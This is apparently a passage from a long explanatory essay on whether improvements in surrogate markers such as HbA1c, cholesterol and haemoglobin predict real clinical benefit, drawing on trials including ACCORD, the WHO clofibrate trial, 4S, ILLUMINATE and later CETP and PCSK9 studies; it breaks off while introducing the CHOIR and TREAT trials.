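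Rosiglitazone causes heart failure, but it is uncertain whether it also causes heart attacks. All three estimates for heart attacks are above 1, but only the oldest has a confidence interval that excludes 1. When Wallach and colleagues added 103 trials for which they had only summary data, their odds ratio fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). RECORD's confidence interval includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43, so it doesn't refute their finding on heart attacks.

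Nobody has established that rosiglitazone increases deaths. The first meta-analysis found a 64% increase in cardiovascular death, but this was based on 61 deaths in total and was not statistically significant. RECORD, which had 131 cardiovascular deaths, found slightly fewer among patients taking rosiglitazone. A small increase is still possible, since the estimate from the patient records is based on only 25 deaths. NEJM Journal Watch reported the 64% increase in 2007, and the FDA's 2018 briefing paper gave the same figure without its confidence interval, so readers of either could easily take the increase as proven.

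Observational studies do show more deaths on rosiglitazone, but only compared with pioglitazone, a related drug. MDedge's *Cardiac Risk Higher With Rosiglitazone Than Pioglitazone* reports a pooled analysis of 16 such studies with 810,000 patients, in which the odds of death were 14% higher on rosiglitazone. Doctors had chosen which drug each patient got. Pioglitazone may also protect the heart. In a randomised trial, it reduced the combined rate of heart attack, stroke and death by 16%, although the trial's main outcome did not improve significantly. Patients could therefore do worse on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone even if rosiglitazone does no harm.

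The two drugs lower glucose in much the same way, so a doctor looking only at HbA1c has no reason to prefer either, but their off-target effects differ. Rosiglitazone raised LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors try to lower, by about 19% in one group of patients. Nissen and Wolski suggested this as one possible cause of the heart attacks, though they said the apparent harm came on too quickly for cholesterol to explain all of it.

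### The ACCORD trial

The ACCORD trial tested whether patients would have fewer heart attacks and strokes if their doctors aimed for a normal HbA1c. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) describes 10,251 patients at 77 centres in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. All had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it, and 35% had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

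The researchers randomly assigned each patient to an HbA1c target, which was below 6.0% in the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the standard group. Doctors could use any drugs on the market to reach the target. Patients in the intensive group came in every month at first and then every two months, and their doctors changed the treatment more than four times a year. Patients in the standard group came in every four months. After a year the median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group, and the gap lasted for the rest of the trial.

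Observational studies implied that a gap of 1.1 points should cut deaths by 12% or 13%. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The researchers moved the intensive group to standard treatment in February 2008, 17 months ahead of schedule. Patients had been followed for three and a half years on average.

| | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
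|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04–1.76) |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62–0.92) |
| Non-fatal strokes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.06 (0.75–1.50) |
| Main outcome (first of the three events above) | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78–1.04) |

That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. The main outcome was still slightly better with intensive treatment, because it counted a death and a non-fatal heart attack as one event each, although a patient would not weigh them equally. Anyone who read only the main outcome would have missed the harm.

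The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST. The confidence interval for deaths barely excludes 1. Total deaths were also one of several secondary outcomes, and Gerstein and colleagues calculate that their 15 tests of secondary outcomes and subgroups had a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the safety committee had been monitoring deaths from the beginning, so nobody picked them out afterwards because they looked bad. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

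### Why did more patients die?

Many doctors suspected *hypoglycaemia*, blood glucose low enough to cause confusion, seizures or death. Each year 3.1% of patients in the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% in the standard group. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a recent review, still presents hypoglycaemia as the accepted explanation. But the committee that examined the causes of death judged that hypoglycaemia was probably responsible for only one death in each group. It may have missed some, because a patient who dies at home of a disturbed heart rhythm is unlikely to have had a glucose test at the time.

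Rosiglitazone is another plausible cause of the deaths, because the intensive group took more of every class of drug. Gerstein and colleagues looked for a link with rosiglitazone, other drugs and weight gain, and found none that explained the deaths. But these analyses are weak because doctors chose the drugs according to how each patient was doing. An interaction between several drugs at high doses would also have been hard to detect.

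The extra deaths may have occurred because doctors lowered glucose too quickly. In the first four months, HbA1c fell by 1.4 points in the intensive group and by 0.6 in the standard group. A later analysis of the trial makes it less likely that the low level itself was dangerous. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the extra deaths occurred only among intensive patients whose average reading stayed high during treatment. If so, the danger may have come from adding drug after drug in patients who did not respond. But, as in CAST, the patients who responded to treatment may already have been healthier.

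One reanalysis reverses the result. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* adjusts statistically for patients who switched treatments during the trial, and concludes that intensive treatment protected patients. This conclusion depends on having measured everything that led patients to switch. The plain comparison of the two randomised groups deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on this.

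### Other trials of intensive treatment

Researchers ran two similar trials at about the same time. A review, *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, compares them with ACCORD:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c at the end, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
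| Deaths from any cause, intensive group | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) | 6.5% more (not significant) |
| Cardiovascular deaths, intensive group | 35% more | 12% fewer (not significant) | 25% more (not significant) |

ADVANCE is the best evidence that a low HbA1c is not deadly in itself. Its intensive patients reached the same 6.4% as those in ACCORD, and no more of them died than under standard treatment. They had started closer to the target and needed a smaller reduction, and only 2.7% had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. VADT, a trial in American veterans, found no significant increase in deaths, but with fewer than 1,800 patients it could not have ruled out an increase as large as the one in ACCORD.

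UKPDS differed from all three because its patients had newly diagnosed diabetes. The intensive group as a whole had no significant change in deaths. However, *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*, a systematic review, reports that overweight patients in that group who took metformin had a 36% lower risk of death than overweight patients on conventional treatment. Home and colleagues point out that the benefit wasn't consistent, since diabetes-related deaths seemed to rise when UKPDS doctors added metformin to a sulphonylurea.

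Lowering blood glucose did not significantly reduce the main cardiovascular outcome of any of the three later trials, according to *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*. Overall, lowering HbA1c protects eyes and kidneys, does little for the heart within about five years, and was probably dangerous when doctors did it quickly with many drugs in people who already had a high risk of heart disease. The FDA now describes glucose targets as something to set for each patient according to age, other illnesses, life expectancy and the risk of hypoglycaemia. A single target for everyone, whether in a doctor's bonus scheme or in software that doses insulin, does not account for those differences.

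### The heart trials that the FDA demanded

In December 2008 the FDA began requiring companies to compare cardiovascular events on new diabetes drugs with those in a control group, under its guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was 1.3 or higher, the company might have to run another trial after approval.

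The number of events determines how precise such a trial is. In a trial with two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. Suppose the drug makes no difference to the heart and the company wants a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8. Using 1.28 for 90% power, in place of 0.84 for 80%, it needs:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln 1.8)² ≈ 122

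The manufacturer of semaglutide set this number of events as the minimum for SUSTAIN-6, a trial with 3,297 patients. Ruling out a risk ratio of 1.3 takes about 610 events. ACCORD's planners expected 2.9% of patients on standard treatment to have an event each year. At that rate, 610 events would take about 21,000 patient-years, or 7,000 patients for three years. A trial that measures HbA1c needs a few hundred patients for six months.

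Companies also had to enrol sicker people. According to the FDA's briefing paper, the main pre-approval trials of liraglutide excluded anyone with significant cardiovascular disease. In the earlier trials of saxagliptin, between 3% and 13% of patients had a history of coronary disease, while nearly 80% of the 16,492 patients in its later heart trial, SAVOR-TIMI, had established cardiovascular disease.

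By October 2018 companies had finished eight of these trials, and none had found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. SAVOR-TIMI did find more hospital admissions for heart failure, the same harm that rosiglitazone causes. But several drugs protected the heart, which nobody had designed the trials to show. In 2015 a trial of an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, showed a benefit in heart failure. The journal AJMC calls this a surprise. Manufacturers then tested these drugs specifically for heart failure, and one trial, DAPA-HF, found a benefit in a group that included people without diabetes, so the benefit can't come only from treating diabetes. HbA1c had not predicted this benefit or the heart failure on rosiglitazone.

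In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance. The draft that replaced it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), no longer recommends that every company rule out a fixed level of cardiovascular risk. It instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in the main trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, and 500 should have moderate or severe kidney disease. The 2023 draft keeps HbA1c as the main measure of whether a drug works.

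After eight trials without an increase in heart attacks or strokes, the FDA had a fair case for relaxing the rule, but 4,000 patient-years is not much data. At the rates in RECORD, a drug that doubled heart failure would produce about 20 cases in that many patient-years, compared with about 9 in a control group of the same size, and chance could just about explain the difference. That much data would not reveal an increase in deaths like the one in ACCORD. Companies now have a commercial reason to run larger trials, because they can win a further approval by proving that a drug benefits the heart. The FDA approved a tablet form of semaglutide for cardiovascular risk in type 2 diabetes in late 2025, according to HCPLive (2026).

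## When does a better cholesterol reading mean a longer life?

HbA1c was a poor guide to which diabetes drugs would protect the heart. Cholesterol has a much better record, and regulators still approve drugs for lowering it before trials have shown whether they prevent heart attacks. In some trials, patients whose cholesterol readings improved had fewer heart attacks, and some lived longer, but in two large randomised trials more of them died than in the control group. The result depended partly on the drug and partly on which kind of cholesterol it changed.

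### LDL and HDL

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that every cell needs. It doesn't dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles made of fat and protein, mostly *low-density lipoprotein*, or LDL. LDL particles can lodge in artery walls, where their cholesterol builds up into plaques. A heart attack usually begins when a plaque ruptures and a clot blocks the artery. *High-density lipoprotein*, or HDL, carries cholesterol from the tissues back to the liver, so people often call it "good" cholesterol.

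Heart attacks are more common in people with high LDL and less common in people with high HDL. NEJM Journal Watch notes that low HDL predicts coronary events even in patients whose treatment keeps their LDL low. It therefore seemed likely that lowering LDL and raising HDL would both prevent heart attacks. Most of the earliest trials measured only total cholesterol, which includes both, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

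### Clofibrate and the early trials

In 1965 doctors in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague began testing clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in healthy men aged 30 to 59. *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reports the results of this trial, which became known as the World Health Organization (WHO) trial. The researchers randomly assigned 10,627 men with cholesterol in the top third, half to clofibrate and half to identical capsules of olive oil. Another 5,118 men, with cholesterol in the lowest third, also took olive oil.

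Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9%, less than the expected 15%. Over an average of 5.3 years, men taking it had 20% fewer major coronary events than men on placebo. Earlier population studies predicted almost exactly that reduction for a 9% fall in cholesterol, so the marker was a good guide to heart disease. The whole reduction was in non-fatal heart attacks, of which there were 131 on clofibrate and 174 on placebo. But 162 men on clofibrate died during the trial or within a year of leaving it, compared with 127 on placebo.

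No single disease explained the extra deaths. Clofibrate causes gallstones, and 59 men taking it had their gall bladders removed, compared with 24 on placebo. Diseases of the liver, gall bladder and intestines, including cancers, killed 19 men on clofibrate and 7 on placebo. However, once the researchers allowed for age, men with naturally low cholesterol died of these diseases almost as often as men on clofibrate. The placebo group may therefore have had unusually few of these deaths by chance, though the low-cholesterol group is a weaker comparison because men were not randomly assigned to it.

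Later reports made the deaths harder to explain. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported 25% more deaths in the clofibrate group after an average of 9.6 years. The researchers did not find the worst outcomes among the men whose cholesterol fell most, as they would expect if low cholesterol itself were dangerous, or among those who took clofibrate longest, as they would expect if the drug were slowly poisoning them. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) reported no excess among the 877 new deaths in another four years of follow-up, which reduced the overall excess to 11%. The difference in cancer deaths also disappeared. IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, reports yearly cancer death rates during treatment of 1.9 per 1,000 men on clofibrate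 and 1.2 on placebo, but by the end of the follow-up both rates were 2.4.

Some of the excess deaths in the original results may have been due to chance, but regulators could hardly assume that about a drug for healthy people. Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines advised doctors to use clofibrate only for a few specific conditions, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament.

Other cholesterol treatments besides clofibrate were also in doubt. Fleming and DeMets cite Gordon's pooled analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones, resins, fibrates (clofibrate's class) and lovastatin, an early statin. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and coronary deaths fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%.

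These figures fit together only if about 70 of every 100 deaths in the control groups were coronary:

70 × 0.91 + 30 × 1.24 ≈ 101

Among healthy people, the coronary share is smaller. In the WHO trial's placebo group it was 48 deaths out of 127, or 38%. With that share, the same two percentages would give:

38 × 0.91 + 62 × 1.24 ≈ 111

A treatment with these effects would make little difference to deaths among heart patients but would raise them by about 11% among healthy men.

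Some doctors concluded that lowering cholesterol was itself dangerous, but the harm could also have come from some of the treatments. Gordon's average covered very different treatments, and a few harmful ones could have produced most of the 24%. A later review, *Assessing possible hazards of reducing serum cholesterol*, supported the second explanation. It found no evidence that lowering cholesterol raised the risk of death from anything except bleeding in the brain, and that risk appeared only at very low cholesterol levels. The review attributed the link between low cholesterol and cancer in observational studies to chance and to illnesses that themselves lower cholesterol.

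### Simvastatin and the later LDL drugs

Statins lower LDL much further than the earlier drugs. They block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, and the liver responds by taking more LDL out of the blood. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994) reported the results of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, the first large trial to test whether a statin prolongs life. All the patients had angina or a previous heart attack. The main outcome was death from any cause, and the researchers planned to continue the trial until about 440 patients had died.

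Over 5.4 years, simvastatin lowered total cholesterol by 25% and LDL by 35%, and raised HDL by 8%. The risk of death fell by 30% (relative risk 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.85).

| | Clofibrate | Placebo | Simvastatin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,331 | 5,296 | 2,221 | 2,223 |
| Coronary deaths | 54 | 48 | 111 | 189 |
| Deaths from other causes | 108 | 79 | 71 | 67 |
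| All deaths | 162 | 127 | 182 | 256 |

Simvastatin prevented many coronary deaths and had little or no effect on deaths from other causes. If lowering cholesterol were dangerous in itself, the 25% fall with simvastatin should have caused more of those other deaths than the 9% fall with clofibrate did. The researchers estimated that treating 100 patients like those in the trial for six years would save four of the nine who would otherwise die of coronary disease.

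Fleming and DeMets pointed out that this result did not prove that patients lived longer because their cholesterol was lower. Statins have other effects, such as reducing inflammation, and one of those might have helped. The best way to find out was to lower LDL with drugs that work differently. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing cholesterol. PCSK9 inhibitors block a protein that destroys the liver's LDL receptors, so the liver keeps more receptors and removes more LDL.

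Both kinds of drug prevented heart attacks in patients already taking a statin. In the IMPROVE-IT trial (2015), with 18,144 patients, ezetimibe lowered average LDL from about 70 to 54 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Over seven years, 32.7% of patients taking ezetimibe had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7% on placebo. In the FOURIER trial (2017), with 27,564 patients, the injected PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab lowered LDL from 92 to 30 mg/dL and reduced these events by 15%.

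Neither trial found fewer deaths. In FOURIER, 444 patients died on evolocumab, compared with 426 on placebo. A trial of alirocumab, a similar drug, found slightly fewer deaths (3.5% against 4.1% on placebo), but this did not count as confirmed under the trial's statistical plan. FOURIER lasted only about two years, and most patients in all three trials were already protected by a statin, so the trials could easily have missed a small effect on survival.

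Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, interviewed Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several large trials of such drugs. Ray counts five different ways of lowering LDL that have reduced cardiovascular events, and expects each fall of 38 mg/dL to reduce them by 22%. As a formula:

relative risk = 0.78^(fall in LDL ÷ 38)

A fall in LDL predicts the direction of a drug's effect on cardiovascular events better than its size. For evolocumab, which lowered LDL by 62 mg/dL, the rule predicts 33% fewer events, about twice the reduction that FOURIER found. The rule fits statin trials, which typically lasted about five years. Plaques take years to grow, so a shorter trial will probably show less benefit.

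### Torcetrapib

By the early 2000s statins were widely used, and drug companies turned to raising HDL. A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. Blocking it raises HDL and lowers LDL, and in rabbits this slowed plaque growth, as Barter (2009) describes in *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management*. Pfizer's CETP inhibitor, torcetrapib, improved both readings, but smaller trials had already shown that it also raised blood pressure.

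Pfizer tested torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial, with 15,067 patients who had cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for FDA approval. Later that week, according to Patient Care Online, the trial's safety board reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others, and Pfizer stopped the trial.

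Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report that after a year on torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25%. Major cardiovascular events were 25% more common on the drug (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and deaths from any cause were 58% more common (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). Patients had been in the trial for only about 18 months, and the planned 4.5 years on the drug would presumably have killed more of them. In other trials, reported in 2007 after ILLUMINATE had stopped, scans of patients' arteries showed no visible effect of torcetrapib on plaque.

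In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, by 5.4 points. It also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Both were off-target effects. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes an analysis that weighs against the obvious explanation for the deaths, the rise in blood pressure. Among patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 points or less, 1.5% died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose more. Deaths were also more common among patients whose potassium had fallen, which fits an effect of aldosterone. These comparisons are only clues, because the researchers made them after seeing the results and did not randomly assign patients to a rise in pressure or a fall in potassium.

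Deaths from causes other than cardiovascular disease also doubled, from 20 to 40, and neither blood pressure nor cholesterol readily explains this increase. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful, which would make every drug of this type dangerous.

### What genes show about LDL and HDL

ILLUMINATE could not show whether raising HDL helps, because any benefit might have been hidden by torcetrapib's other effects. Genetic studies offered a way to examine HDL without a drug. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and which one is a matter of chance. If a variant of the gene lowers LDL, nature has in effect run a randomised trial of lower LDL that begins at conception. Researchers can compare carriers of the variant with everyone else, and because carriers don't choose their genes, differences in diet, smoking or income should largely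 cancel out. This method is called *Mendelian randomisation*. On a logarithmic scale of risk, the basic calculation is:

effect of marker on risk = effect of variant on risk ÷ effect of variant on marker

The calculation is valid only if the variant affects the disease through that marker alone. A variant that raises HDL and also lowers a harmful fat would make HDL look more protective than it is.

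In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues studied Americans with genetic variants that weaken PCSK9. White carriers of one variant had 15% lower LDL than other white participants and 47% less coronary disease over 15 years. They benefited more than patients have from drugs that lower LDL much further, probably because the carriers had had low LDL all their lives. The finding gave companies a strong reason to develop PCSK9 inhibitors.

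In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues tested both kinds of cholesterol. They estimated the odds of a heart attack for people whose level was one standard deviation higher, first from ordinary observational studies and then from sets of gene variants:

| One standard deviation higher | Odds ratio, observational | Odds ratio, genetic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
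| HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |

The genetic evidence supports LDL as a cause of heart attacks, but most of HDL's apparent protection disappears in it. The confidence interval for HDL still allows a modest benefit, so a second test by Voight and colleagues is useful. They studied a single variant that raises HDL and has little effect on other fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else (odds ratio 0.99, 0.88 to 1.11). People with low HDL are more likely to smoke, be overweight and have diabetes, which probably explains much of their higher rate of heart attacks.

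### The other CETP inhibitors

Three companies continued to develop CETP inhibitors after torcetrapib, and their trial results are fairly consistent with the genetic studies. Dalcetrapib best isolated the effect of HDL, because it raised HDL by about 30% and barely changed LDL. In a trial of nearly 16,000 patients (2012), it had no effect on cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, and in a trial of 30,449 patients (2017) it reduced major coronary events by 9% over four years. It also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, most of which is LDL, by 17 mg/dL. Under Ray's rule, that drop alone would reduce events by about 10%, so the doubling of HDL seems to have added almost nothing.

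Evacetrapib's results are harder to explain. In a 2017 trial of 12,092 patients, it more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by 31%, but it did not reduce cardiovascular events in just over two years. The trial may have been too short to show a benefit, and standard laboratory tests overstate how much drugs like it lower LDL.

None of the three drugs increased deaths, so torcetrapib probably killed people through effects other than blocking CETP. Lowering LDL does prevent heart attacks, but a drug that lowers it can still do more harm than good through its other effects, as torcetrapib did. Clofibrate had done the same while lowering total cholesterol. Researchers can find such harm only by testing each drug. HDL was a misleading marker for every drug developed to raise it. If a marker doesn't cause the disease, even a perfectly safe drug won't help patients by changing it.

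Companies now promote CETP inhibitors for their effect on LDL. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports a conference talk that recommended them for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL goals. The newest, obicetrapib, lowered LDL by about a third in its main trial. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 on condition that the company supplies the final results of PREVAIL, an outcome trial, according to *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of a company filing.

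### A causal marker that failed

Good genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a drug will work. *Lipoprotein(a)*, or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and a person's level is mostly inherited. People with variants that raise it have more heart disease, so researchers had the same kind of genetic evidence for Lp(a) as for LDL. In November 2026, they reported the first trial to test whether lowering Lp(a) prevents heart attacks and strokes. In a trial of more than 8,300 patients, the drug pelacarsen reduced Lp(a) by 78% but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

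Ray still believes that Lp(a) causes heart disease, and told Campbell that the drug may have come too late. All the patients already had cardiovascular disease and were receiving treatment for their other risk factors. A drug lowers a marker for only a few years, often after the damage has been done, whereas genes can lower it for a lifetime. Ray's explanation is plausible but needs testing in healthier people or over a longer period. Until then, lowering Lp(a) has no proven benefit for the heart. The case for lowering LDL is much stronger because it rests on trials of several kinds of drug as well as on genetic evidence.

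### Enlicitide

On 16 July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, because it lowers LDL. After 24 weeks, LDL was 56% lower than on placebo in one trial and 59% lower in another, according to its manufacturer, Merck (2026). The reductions lasted for up to two years of treatment (Steinzor, 2026, *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*). Doctors have been able to prescribe the drug since August, but the FDA has not approved it for preventing heart attacks or strokes, which limits it to use alongside statins, according to Hovnanians (2026) in *The Benefits and Limits of Enlicitide, With Ninel Hovnanians, MD*.

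Ray expects enlicitide to prevent heart attacks because it acts on the same protein as the injected drugs and lowers LDL in the same way. That is a good reason, probably better than regulators have for most surrogates. But enlicitide is a different kind of molecule from the injected antibodies, so it could have off-target effects that they don't have.

The two approval trials together had 3,207 patients, too few to detect harm on the scale of torcetrapib's. In ILLUMINATE, 0.8% of the patients on atorvastatin alone died in about 18 months. At that rate, about five of every 2,000 people taking a harmless drug for 24 weeks would die, compared with about eight if the drug were as dangerous as torcetrapib. Merck is running a trial, CORALreef Outcomes, to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths among more than 14,500 people. The company planned for it to last until about 2029.

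## How often do gains in a marker fail to reach the patient?

Doctors who prescribe enlicitide before its outcome trial ends are relying on a lower LDL reading to mean fewer heart attacks. One way to judge that decision is to ask how often improving a marker has failed to help patients. A list of disasters can't answer this, because people remember those cases for how shocking they were. People who warn against surrogates often give such lists. On GeriPal, a blog about the care of older people, Ken Covinsky lists clofibrate, encainide and rosiglitazone, and finds it curious that there is so much enthusiasm for surrogates in trials of dementia drugs.

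When a treatment improves a marker, the clinical outcome may improve less than the marker suggested, stay the same, or get worse. Evolocumab reduced cardiovascular events by about half as much as its effect on LDL predicted. Evacetrapib left the outcome unchanged, and outcomes got worse in CAST and with torcetrapib. Only a worse outcome counts as a *reversal*. Surveys of surrogates mostly measure how closely a treatment's effect on the marker matches its effect on the outcome, and hardly any count reversals.

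### Surveys of many trials

Researchers can test a surrogate by checking across many randomised trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the clinical outcome most. They usually report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the two effects are unrelated and 1 if they rise together exactly in a straight line. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that the surrogate accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and one of 0.85 leaves 28%.

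*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) covers 36 articles of this kind on cancer, with 65 correlations between a surrogate and overall survival. Of these correlations, 34 (52%) were 0.7 or lower, and only 15 (23%) reached 0.85. Only five of the articles tried to include unpublished trials, and those five analysed 352 of the 684 trials that qualified. If companies are less likely to publish trials in which tumours shrank but patients lived no longer, the true correlations are lower.

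Outside cancer, the main problem is a lack of evidence. For *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a team led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University examined 37 markers from the FDA's table of surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases. For 22 of the markers, the team found no meta-analysis of trials that compared effects on the marker with effects on any clinical outcome. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. Researchers had calculated correlations for 59 of these pairs, and only 10 pairs had at least one correlation of 0.85 or higher. The 50 pairs without a correlation had other kinds of results, and 26 of them had at least one that was statistically significant.

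The FDA had led people to expect more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, agency officials once stated that when a surrogate supported a full approval, the evidence usually included at least a meta-analysis of trials. The FDA may have seen unpublished company data, so the 22 markers could have better support than they appear to, but doctors and patients can't check that data. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers*, quotes Wallach asking the agency to add a summary of the evidence for each marker to its table, or to state that there is none.

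A newer review of colorectal cancer shows how much a surrogate's reliability depends on the setting. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) covers 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival. The one that did well was *disease-free survival*, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, after treatment for colon cancer that had not spread to distant organs. It accounted for 92% of the variation in treatments' effects on survival in the median evaluation. For cancer that had spread, the medians were 55% for progression-free survival and 33% for response rate. The remaining surrogates were unreliable.

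The type of drug matters too. DeMets and colleagues discuss 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation with survival was 0.57 for response rate and 0.42 for progression-free survival (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). These drugs can control a tumour for years in some patients, and an early scan misses much of that benefit, so the surrogates may make a drug look worse than it is.

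A low correlation means that nobody can work out a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on the tumour. It doesn't mean that the treatments are harmful or ineffective. If every drug in a survey lengthened life by two months, however much it shrank tumours, the correlation would be zero, but every drug would still be worth having.

Regulators and health services often make decisions without such a check. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* reviewed FDA approvals of cancer drugs and found no formal analysis of how the surrogate related to survival for 14 of 25 accelerated approvals and 11 of 30 traditional ones. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates and gave a measure of association for six.

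### What became of the approved drugs

Another approach is to count how many drugs that regulators approved on surrogates later helped patients. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival* describes Kim and Prasad's study of 36 such cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for five drugs and no improvement for 18, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown.

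A later study found somewhat better results. It covered 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that 43% of them had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Excluding the seven drugs whose trials were still under way, the share is about half, compared with five out of 23 in the earlier study. The later study also considered quality of life, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

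Some of the remaining drugs may still help patients. A trial may miss a real effect on survival because too few patients have died, or because patients in the control group switched to the new drug when their cancer grew. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* used simulated trials of cancer screening to measure the first problem. In the simulations, the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for cancer deaths, but trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancers and only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Many trials would therefore wrongly suggest that a valid surrogate had failed.

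Other evidence suggests that benefits are often real but smaller than they first appear. In 2013 Oriana Ciani and colleagues compared 84 trials that had a surrogate as their main outcome with 101 trials that directly measured something patients care about. Treatments looked about 47% more effective in the surrogate trials (ratio of odds ratios 1.47, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01). The trials tested different treatments, so the comparison is approximate.

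The improvement in the marker can itself be smaller in later trials. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* (Wallach, Ciani and colleagues, 2018) matched trials that supported FDA approvals with later trials of the same drugs. For yes-or-no surrogates, such as whether a patient responded, effects were 50% larger in the original trials. For surrogates measured on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, the paper found no difference on average.

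### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to produce red blood cells, so patients become anaemic. Manufactured versions of the hormone reliably raise haemoglobin. Kidney patients with higher haemoglobin tend to live longer, so doctors began aiming for levels close to those of healthy people. Two large randomised trials tested this approach.

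CHOIR (2006) compared two haemoglobin targets, 13.5 and 11.3 grams per decilitre, in patients taking epoetin alfa. TREAT (2009) compared darbepoetin alfa, with a target of 13, with a placebo in patients with diabetes. Patients in the placebo group received darbepoetin if their haemoglobin fell below 9. The main outcome in both trials was death, heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and in TREAT it also included hospital admission for ischaemia.

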